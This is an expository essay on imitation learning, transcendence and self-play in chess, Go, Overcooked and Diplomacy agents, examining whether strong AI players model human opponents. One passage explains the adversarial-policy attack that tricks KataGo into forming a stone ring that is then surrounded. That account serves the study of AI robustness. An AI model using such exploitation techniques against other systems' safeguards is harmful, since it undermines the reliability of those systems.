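At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives ChessFormer 1000 a rating of about 1450. Even a rating of 1450 implies an expected score of 93% against a player rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither network exceeded its cap, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not outplay the players it learned from at any temperature.

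These ratings depend on a chain of comparisons from people to Maia, from Maia to Stockfish and from Stockfish to ChessFormer. The Stockfish ratings alone have margins of error of 45 to 59 points. Errors of that size could hardly account for a 450-point lead, but they matter more for ChessFormer 1300, which led by about 200 points.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the resulting chances of winning. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but above 5 points in some. That pattern fits the voting explanation, since a weak player may play sensibly for many moves and then blunder at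 a critical moment.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and the share among its top five from 56.3% to 66.9%. Even at the lower temperature, about a third of the moves were outside the top five, though some of these may have been nearly as good.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not improve on its players

The researchers' explanation is that stronger players make less varied choices. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 is not simply a careless player rated 2000. To test this, they measured the diversity of moves in each position by the normalized entropy

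H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂(number of legal moves)

where p is the share of players who chose each move. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. They used about 3,000 positions from each dataset that had each occurred more than 100 times. Average diversity was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

This supports the explanation only weakly. Positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endings, while many decisive blunders happen in between. Entropy also doesn't depend on which moves are good. In the position with scattered mistakes, H is 0.44 if there are 30 legal moves. It would still be 0.44 if the popular move were a blunder and one of the five rarer moves were best, but the vote would always choose the blunder.

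All three networks were the same size and ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as such a network can play. Karvonen's network of that size also played below the average level of the people it had learned from. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would test this. If it played better than the people in those games, a lack of diversity could not have been what limited the smaller one.

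Every Maia engine also plays above the level of its training games, according to Anderson and colleagues. They likened playing the engine trained on games by players rated 1100–1200 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That engine plays at about 1500 and later inspired the *Transcendence* study, according to a summary of the paper on the website of Harvard's Kempner Institute.

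Ratings shown on Lichess do not fully agree. In snapshots of blitz ratings, the Maia engine trained on 1100-rated players is rated 1434, while the one trained on 1900-rated players is rated only 1686. These ratings depend on the opponents each engine meets, so the comparison is rough. But Maia receives the board directly, so ChessFormer's need to reconstruct it from text can't be the whole reason imitation works less well at higher levels.

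Calculation is probably part of the reason. Neither Maia nor ChessFormer searches ahead, and a vote can't supply a long calculation that the network can't reproduce. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Allie matched players rated 2500 only when it also searched. A network can learn some of the results of search if it is trained on Stockfish's evaluations, as in Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), but it is then learning from an engine rather than from people's moves.

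### Teachers who know different things

The proof that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Chess games don't fit this assumption, because players choose their openings and so reach some positions more often than other players do. *Transcendence* notes that an imitator might do better when the assumption doesn't hold, through a Bayesian weighting of the teachers, but leaves the analysis to later work.

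*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "skill denoising", in which scattered errors cancel out, from "skill selection", in which the people most likely to supply an answer are also the most likely to be right.

For example, Ann finds the best move in 80% of French Defense positions and 40% of Sicilian Defense positions, while Ben does the reverse. Each averages 60% if the openings are equally common in the test. But each mostly plays the opening they know, so Ann supplies 75% of the French Defense moves in the data and Ben 75% of the Sicilian ones. In either opening, a perfect imitator finds the best move with probability

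0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7

It outplays both of them without lowering the temperature. In general, an imitator of two teachers a and b can do this only if the average of

(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b)

over the test positions is above zero. In the example, taking the chance of finding the best move as the reward, the average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The network doesn't have to recognize Ann or Ben to benefit. It only needs to learn which moves people play in each opening.

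Selection can also go wrong. Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that we should expect a language model to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, since astrologers write most of the text about it. Similarly, if only weak players choose an unsound opening, a chess network would learn to play it as they do.

Abreu and colleagues tested their ideas with language models trained on invented facts. Each simulated expert knew some facts and had wrong beliefs about others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and erred independently, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it did little better than a single expert. In the selection experiments, some experts knew only 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew, and with enough of these experts, the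 model was almost always right.

These experiments are less informative about shared misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for these misconceptions, but they generated each expert's false beliefs separately. A better test would give most of the nonexperts the same false belief and vary how often they wrote about it.

A third kind, "skill generalization", combines knowledge from different people when no single person has all of it. For example, one expert might know where a person works, and another where that employer is based. A model trained on such facts gave the right city 34% of the time when asked directly, compared with 20% for a method based on simple word associations. It was right more than 60% of the time when it could first write down the intermediate fact.

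Voting in chess requires no such combination. Cunningham distinguishes beating the best person overall from beating the best answer that anyone gives on every question. A vote can do the first, but in a familiar position it only selects a move that some people already play. *Transcendence* likewise describes its result as the removal of errors and offers no evidence that a network can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu and colleagues say that their three kinds leave out "skill discovery".

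### Whether the network still needs a player model

Temperature only changes how the program picks a move from the network's output probabilities, so lowering it can't remove the network's model of human players. ChessFormer has the same weights at a temperature of 0.001 as at 1, and computes the same activations from the same game text. Outplaying people is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped representing them.

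Voting also doesn't require a player model, since it can work in a network that treats all players alike. But information about the player can correct a vote that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose half the players in the trap position are strong and half are weak. Strong players find the best move 65% of the time and fall for the trap 25% of the time, while weak players find the best move 15% of the time and fall for the trap 65% of the time. These rates average to the 40% and 45% in the original example.

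If earlier moves raise the probability that the player is strong to 0.8, the best move has a probability of

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.55

and the trap has 0.33. The most probable move is now the right one. The switch happens once the probability of a strong player passes 0.56.

This effect could reinforce itself, since a network that avoids scattered mistakes produces a record like a strong player's, which should improve its next prediction. It could also make a network play worse after a bad start, which is how Karvonen explains Chess-GPT's weak play after random opening moves.

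Nobody has established how much ChessFormer depends on such inference. *Transcendence* includes a map of the network's final activations, but the map offers no evidence that the network distinguishes one person from another. The paper describes the activations as capturing "the identity of the black and white player", but the Kempner Institute summary refers to the player's color, and the map is shaded by each side's chance of winning. A direct test would be to find a skill direction in ChessFormer, remove it and repeat the matches against Stockfish.

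Some systems explicitly estimate their teachers' skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a program that learns to control a simulated four-legged robot, using a scoring model to separate good demonstrations from bad ones. In one test, the scoring model was 99.9% accurate when the researchers set the expected level of expertise at 0.3, but averaged only 60% when they set it at 0.1. Modeling teachers can therefore help a program choose whom to copy, but a wrong assumption about their skill can lead it to choose badly.

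A more direct approach is to ask a player model for a stronger player than any in the data. *Transcendence* mentions this as a separate route, based on earlier work in which a network received a target score higher than any in its training data. Carlson tried something similar with Maia-3 by raising both players' ratings to 3200 in three positions. The predictions changed only slightly in the opening and endgame positions, but in the middlegame position the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

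Maia-3 could not have learned much about this range from its training data. Monroe and colleagues grouped all games with an average rating above 2600 together and gave that group no more weight than a single 100-point band below it. Three positions are too few to measure playing strength, but they suggest that a high rating input does not reliably produce superhuman moves from a network trained on human records.

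### Mistakes that survive the vote

When players vote on a move, a mistake still wins if it is more popular than any other move. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a real game, a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia engines predict for players rated up to about 1500. A committee of 1100-rated players would choose it.

In the 1.15 million positions that Jiao and colleagues selected, Maia-2's most probable move at its lowest rating setting is a blunder. Sampling at a low temperature would make the model play these blunders more often.

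Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong outside games. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions and found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

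Repeating the vote doesn't help when a model already favors a wrong answer. *SIMIT* (2026) analyzes models that answer a question many times and then train on agreement with their own most common answer. If a wrong answer starts with a probability of at least 0.75 and the model produces 32 answers per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of still being the most common after ten rounds. The calculation applies to training on only one question, and a model that trains on many may learn something from the others that corrects the error.

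ChessFormer 1000 should therefore still fall for traps that catch most players rated 1000, even though it plays at about 1500. Its rating does not show how often this happens, because a network can gain hundreds of points by avoiding blunders that vary from player to player while still making every blunder that most players make. Comparing its mistakes with those of the players it learned from and those of people rated 1500 would show which group's mistakes they resemble more.

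## Whether self-play training leaves human players out

ChessFormer can outplay the people it learned from, but its training data consisted entirely of their games. Programs that learn by self-play are a better test of whether a strong network needs a model of human players. If their training includes no human data, they should have no way to learn how people play.

### How search replaced human games

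The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a policy network that first learned to predict moves in human experts' games and then improved through self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the company wanted to drop the first step because human expertise in many fields is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. DeepMind's new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights.

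Human games had given AlphaGo a policy good enough to guide its search and a wide variety of positions to learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, the search supplied better moves for the network to copy, by simulating 1,600 lines of play before each move. To vary the positions, the program chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. It also added noise to the policy, so that it sometimes tried moves to which the network had given a low probability.

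Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. That match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, because Master also used hand-designed features. The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games alone. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

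AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) followed its progress over a million training steps. The first games were completely random, and from them the network learned mainly which moves are legal. Between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps it learned what the pieces are worth, and between 25,000 and 60,000 it settled on standard openings.

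Leela Chess Zero still uses this method. For their 2026 study, Monroe and colleagues trained a new Leela network on games an earlier one had played against itself in 2024. The engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger with the new network than with an older one of similar size. Versions of Leela with the new architecture beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout event and won two larger tournaments.

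A network's name and architecture don't show how it learned, though. A user's blog post on Lichess describes Elite Leela, which has Leela's architecture but learned from more than 20 million games between strong human players.

### Why facts about players have no route in

The weights of a self-play network, W, are the result of a computation with three inputs: the rules of the game R, the developers' design choices D, and random numbers. Let H stand for the facts about how people play, such as the 60 in 100 who capture the pawn in the queen-trap position. Once the rules and the design are fixed, only the random numbers can change the weights, and those have nothing to do with people. So

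I(H; W | R, D) = 0

If 90 people in 100 captured the pawn instead of 60, AlphaZero would finish training with the same weights. Maia's weights would be different.

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that computation can lose information about its input but never add any. Information about people can therefore reach the weights only through the rules or the design:

I(H; W) ≤ I(H; R, D)

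Knowing the rules of chess is enough to guess some human moves. For example, a person whose queen has just been captured will usually recapture if possible. A self-play network can predict this without having learned anything specific to people, because recapturing is a good move.

The argument applies to what a network learns in training, not to what it receives during a game. AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions, so when it plays a person, some evidence about that person enters its activations. But it would learn to use such evidence only if its training rewarded it for doing so.

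### How human information could leak in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaZero's developers built into it. They gave the program the rules and an input shaped like the board. They also scaled the noise in its search to the typical number of legal moves, and counted a game as a draw if it exceeded a limit based on typical game length.

Developers' choices of settings could carry very little information about how people play. Even if developers picked ten settings from 1,000 options each, guided entirely by human play, those choices would carry at most 10 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 100 bits. Maia-2's average loss is about 2 bits per move, so 100 bits could record about 50 human moves. The real choices surely carry much less, because developers mostly keep the settings that make a program stronger. AlphaGo Zero's developers, for instance, tuned its search by the results of self-play.

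Much more information about human players could enter through the starting positions. A developer might start some self-play games from positions in human records, so that the network trains on openings people like. Its training data would then reflect which positions people reach, although the program would still choose every later move. AlphaZero's developers used popular human openings only to test the finished program against Stockfish.

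Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from Lichess games, so neither the positions nor the moves evaluated came from self-play. The network's target in each position is Stockfish's evaluation, which doesn't depend on how many people reached that position. If the queen-trap position led to a capture in 60 of those games and a retreat in 40, the frequencies in the data would reflect those choices, but a network with unlimited capacity and data would learn the evaluations and keep no trace of the frequencies. A real network is likely to be most accurate on the kinds of position it saw most often, so its errors could reveal which positions are common in human games. Allie can learn far more about human players from the results of games between people, which directly reflect their mistakes.

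Human positions don't seem necessary for strength. When Monroe and colleagues compared networks without search, the largest one from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299. The new Leela network was rated 2374 when it chose its most probable move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move.

Information can also leak from one engine to another, making the origin of training data harder to trace. Stockfish's developers now train its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Anyone who trains a network on Stockfish's evaluations therefore indirectly uses knowledge from self-play, combined with a search that people wrote by hand.

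### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They ran the network on positions from 100,000 human games and fitted linear probes at every layer, at many stages of training. The concepts included simple ones, such as having two bishops, and complex ones, such as king safety. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the network's raw input and to random numbers.

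Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from its input. Stockfish 8 is an older version of the engine that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula, and a probe partway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in its total evaluation. The researchers also fitted piece values to AlphaZero's own evaluations, and these values settled close to those in chess books.

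It may seem surprising that a program without human data contains human concepts. But McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the position. Once the position is known, the concept has only one possible value, so

I(player; concept | position) = 0

People and AlphaZero both keep track of pieces and threats because it helps them win. A probe for king safety can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing about people. A player's rating, however, is not determined by the position, because two players with different ratings can reach the same one.

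In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant imagines a core of decision-making that people use but that isn't specific to people. A system could contain such a core without containing information about humans. Knowledge of a rook's value seems to be of this kind.

Some of the concepts include human judgments. For example, Stockfish 8's programmers decided how many points each kind of threat was worth. But the probe learns those weights from its training labels, so its success shows that AlphaZero's activations contain the quantities the formula combines. It doesn't show that AlphaZero has learned the programmers' opinions.

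One probe of AlphaZero detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero takes account of its opponent's possible moves and their consequences. This is a model of what the rules allow an opponent to do. A player model would also represent which of those moves a particular person is likely to find.

Researchers could look for a player model directly by running Leela on human games and training a probe to predict the players' ratings. The probe's accuracy would be another useful baseline for Karvonen's skill probe, because Leela's training did not reward estimating anyone's rating.

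### Openings with and without human history

AlphaZero independently found all 12 of the most popular human openings and played each often at some point in training. AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences that Go professionals use, but later preferred previously unknown variations.

McGrath and colleagues compared the variety of AlphaZero's first moves with that of five centuries of human games, using entropy as the measure. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits, with all 20 possible first moves equally likely, and ended at between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. Human variety grew from 0.33 bits in games before 1800, equivalent to little more than one move, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to almost four.

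AlphaZero's move probabilities narrowed during training, while human players' choices broadened over time, but this difference is poor evidence that human data was absent. A network trained on human games would also start with nearly equal probabilities and then narrow them. The final spread of probabilities isn't decisive either, because the noise in AlphaZero's training games keeps some probability on every move.

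Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening, are more informative. Four training runs that differed only in their random numbers did not all settle on the same reply. Two adopted the Berlin Defense soon after mastering the basics and gave it a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave nearly as much to the traditional pawn move. Human masters long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, made it fashionable. The two replies are about equally good, so chance could decide between them, and human tradition had no influence on the outcome.

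### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

If AlphaZero's knowledge comes from the game rather than from people, some of it may be new to them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for such knowledge and tried to teach it to four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik.

They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helped to explain a plan found by its search. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent through examples. To check for novelty, they recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on human games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from these directions:

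novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If a concept had an error of 0.3 with the human games and 0.2 with AlphaZero's, its novelty would be 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

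| Grandmaster | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. The grandmasters would then have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The improvement is probably too large to be luck, but the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and practice with any difficult puzzles might also have helped. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but played another.

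The grandmasters also found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so not every idea was new to them. The novelty test compares directions in AlphaZero's activations rather than what people know. Still, the study is good evidence that self-play produced useful ideas that strong players often miss. AlphaZero didn't need a model of its students, because Schut and colleagues selected the concepts and designed the lessons.

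### Predicting people without human games

Comparing the networks' moves with human moves offers a check on these arguments. AlphaGo Zero picked the same move as human professionals in 49.0% of positions after three days of training, and the larger version did so in 51.3% after 40 days. Silver and colleagues' network trained on human games matched 54.3%. Those games were between amateurs, so training on professional games might have widened the gap. But most of the ability to predict professionals' moves evidently comes from the ability to play Go well. In chess, where many of the people tested are much weaker, Leela matches around 43% of moves and Maia up to 53%.

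AlphaGo Zero predicted the results of professional games better than the human-trained network did. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207, where always predicting an even game would give 0.25. The comparison somewhat favors AlphaGo Zero, because the researchers gave game results very little weight when they trained the other network. Still, a program can predict which professional will win by evaluating the position well, without any information about the players.

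Early in training, self-play programs also resemble human beginners in some ways. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated greedily on capturing stones. Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero and found that the earliest one misjudged the value of pieces and a later one underestimated attacks on its king. Human players often go through similar stages. But the likeness is only general, since no version of Leela that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched weak players' moves much better than it matched strong players' moves.

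### Weaknesses that people don't share

A program can also learn things in a very different order from a person. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, after it had learned much subtler things.

Some gaps remain even in superhuman programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, though it didn't play Go well in general. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo responded to the danger too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against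 the attack.

Maia predicts errors that many people make, and that become rarer as players improve. KataGo makes an error that strong human players can recognize and exploit, although it would otherwise beat them easily. The error probably survived because copies of KataGo have little reason to build such a ring when they play each other. If KataGo had learned its weaknesses from people, they should have been more like human weaknesses.

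### Why the result may be special to chess and Go

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let U(π, σ) be a player's average score with policy π against an opponent with policy σ. The best score that the player can guarantee is

V = max over π of min over σ of U(π, σ)

A player who follows the policy that achieves this maximum will score at least V on average against anyone, whether a beginner or a perfect machine, so sound play requires no knowledge of the opponent. KataGo's losses are consistent with this because the guarantee applies only to perfect play.

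A program that expects perfect play can fail to take full advantage of a weak opponent. Suppose that one move leads to a certain draw, worth half a point. Another wins if the opponent misses a difficult reply and loses otherwise. Against a perfect opponent the second move is worth nothing, so the program will take the draw. If 70% of players rated 1100 miss the reply, the second move is worth an average of 0.7 points against them. Schut and colleagues note that people often complicate a drawn position in the hope of a mistake, whereas AlphaZero looks for the best move against an equally strong opponent.

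A self-play network learns by playing against itself, and it plays far from perfectly, especially early in training. Its evaluations therefore reflect the mistakes of a fallible player. Learning to recognize different levels of skill would help it little, however. Both sides in AlphaZero's training games use the same network and the same amount of search, so the mutual information between the player and the next move, given the position, is close to zero. It isn't exactly zero over the whole of training, because the data mix games from slightly older and newer versions of the network. Estimating skill would be much more useful to a program trained against opponents of very different strengths, even if none of them were human.

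Self-play can also produce habits that work only with a partner who shares them. The four AlphaZero runs differed on the Ruy Lopez without hurting their play, because Black doesn't need White to expect a particular reply. But in a game where two partners win only if they both choose left or both choose right, a program could learn by self-play to choose left every time. It would win every game with its own copy and lose every game with a human partner who chooses right. The rules don't favor either choice, so the program couldn't learn from self-play which one people make. Agents for Diplomacy and Hanabi face this problem when they work with people.

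## Diplomacy and Hanabi agents that plan around human behavior

Always choosing left in the left-or-right game is a *convention*, a habit that works only because others share it. A game with ten such choices would have 1,024 equally good conventions, and a program can't learn from self-play which one people use.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they make soup by putting three onions in a pot and deliver it as often as they can. Rohin Shah later discussed human models with Garrabrant.

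Some of the agents trained only with copies of themselves, while others trained with a network that had learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with a second imitation network that stood in for a human. In a trial with 60 people, the agents trained with an imitation network did better than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best self-play agents in the other two.

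The self-play agents failed because of their habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and they kept colliding with their human partner until the partner gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one.

### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy has far more room for conventions. Seven players command units on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Everyone writes orders in secret, and the orders take effect at once. Because all units are equally strong, an attack usually needs another unit's support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design forces players to form alliances, since nobody can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players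 can't send messages, so they must signal their intentions through their orders.

A supporting order must exactly match the move it supports. If Italy supports an Austrian attack on one province while Austria attacks another, the support is wasted, though either plan would have worked if both players had chosen it.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an early agent called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA from random weights, entirely by self-play. On a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum like chess, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players.

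The same method gave a very different result with seven players. The table shows the average score of one agent in games with six copies of another. Scores depend on how many supply centers each player holds at the end, and seven equally good players would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent used DORA's training method, but began with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose moves during self-play.

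| Single agent | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did somewhat worse than average among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot among DORAs scored almost nothing. This suggests that the agents follow incompatible conventions, not simply that one is stronger. A second training run of DORA, identical except for its random numbers, supports this explanation, since one agent from either run scored only 3% to 8% among six from the other.

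### Staying close to an anchor policy

An agent can avoid such foreign conventions by seeking reward while staying close to a policy learned from human games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their method piKL and the human policy the *anchor policy*. If u(a) is the expected reward of move a, τ(a) its probability under the anchor, and π(a) the probability the agent gives it, piKL looks for the π that maximizes

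Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the anchor, and λ sets the price of each nat of divergence.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot help, so every move must offer the same marginal gain. Differentiating with respect to π(a) gives that gain:

u(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ

Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

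π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

where the symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose people choose the first of two moves with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The agent then chooses the second move with probability

0.3 e^(1/λ) / (0.7 + 0.3 e^(1/λ))

The probability of choosing the better move is 0.32 when λ is 10, 0.54 when λ is 1, and more than 0.999 when λ is 0.1. At λ = 1, the mixed policy has an expected reward of 0.54 and a penalty of 0.12, for a total of 0.42. Copying the anchor would give a total of 0.30. Always choosing the better move would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.20 for straying from human play, for a total of −0.20.

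When two moves have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio between their anchor probabilities, so the move that humans play more often remains more likely. A move with zero probability under the anchor still has zero probability under the formula.

In the left-or-right game, a small λ anchors agents only weakly to human play and can leave them stuck in a convention that people rarely use. Suppose people choose right 90% of the time, and two piKL agents both start by always choosing left. If each repeatedly applies the formula to the other's latest policy with λ = 1, they soon choose right about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, they keep choosing left, because the reward for matching the partner outweighs the penalty for departing from human play.

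In Diplomacy, the reward for a move also depends on what the other six players do at the same time. The program first takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from the human-trained network. It then simulates many rounds of choices, adjusting each player's policy with a version of the formula that uses each move's average reward so far. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies over all rounds. Jacob and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the final policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is an upper limit on the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 10 keeps the divergence to 0.1 nats or less.

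### Playing better and predicting people better

Ordinary tree search in chess and Go programs already does something similar, so they need no new algorithm. The constant c in the search rule sets how much weight the policy gets. If the policy is learned from human games, a large c keeps the search close to human play.

Jacob and colleagues tested this with three of the original Maia networks and a Go network trained on professional games. The search simulated 50 lines of play per move. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version matched.

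| Players predicted | Network alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia a worse predictor, but they used a standard engine's settings. When the human policy was given more weight, search improved the predictions slightly, and some of these versions also won more than 90% of their games against the network alone. The gain was largest for the strongest players, who presumably look further ahead. Predicting their moves required a smaller c, which gives the human policy less weight.

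In Diplomacy, the anchor let piKL play better while still predicting human orders, though it didn't clearly improve the predictions. With λ = 0.1, piKL matched human orders about as often as the anchor policy did and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it was stronger and predicted people better than a search with no anchor. DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders, and the human-started agent matched 37.8%. Starting from human games is therefore not enough to keep an agent's play human if later training can change it freely.

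### Diplodocus and its range of players

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally willing to depart from common habits in search of reward. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead drew λ at random for each player in every round of planning. A high λ represents a player who mostly follows habit, while a low λ represents one who finds the most rewarding moves.

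In the two-move example, suppose half the players have a λ of 10 and half have a λ of 0.1. On average, they choose the better move with probability 0.66. A single λ of about 0.66 would give the same probability, but the mixture predicts more mistakes when more is at stake. If the better move's advantage grew from 1 to 5, the single λ would predict a mistake only 0.1% of the time, while the mixture would predict one 29% of the time because half the players would still be following habit.

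This method produced an agent called Diplodocus. It models the other players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it seeks reward while expecting the other players to act more like humans. The anchor policy never changes during self-play training. DORA's play became less human-like as it trained, whereas a version called Diplodocus-High became much stronger and remained good at predicting human moves.

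Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six anonymous humans, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against a network that imitates people. The table ranks the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Participant | Games | Average score | Elo rank |
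|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. In a separate test against a mix of other programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot suffered from training against an imitator that blunders more than people do.

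Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another very weak, so expert opinion is uncertain evidence here. Their comments on DORA are more consistent. One wrote that it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack and did not account for players who act out of vindictiveness. DORA presumably had little reason to learn about such behavior because it trained only against copies of itself.

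Diplodocus's planner uses the same range of λ values for all its opponents, so it does not model them as individuals. Human players learn whom to trust and ally with, though the tournament's anonymity made this harder.

### Cicero and conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate between turns, and a self-play agent would almost certainly not invent English. For this version, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), which combines a language model with piKL-style planning. Cicero uses its conversations to infer what the other players believe and intend, plans its orders around those predictions, and then writes messages that serve the plan.

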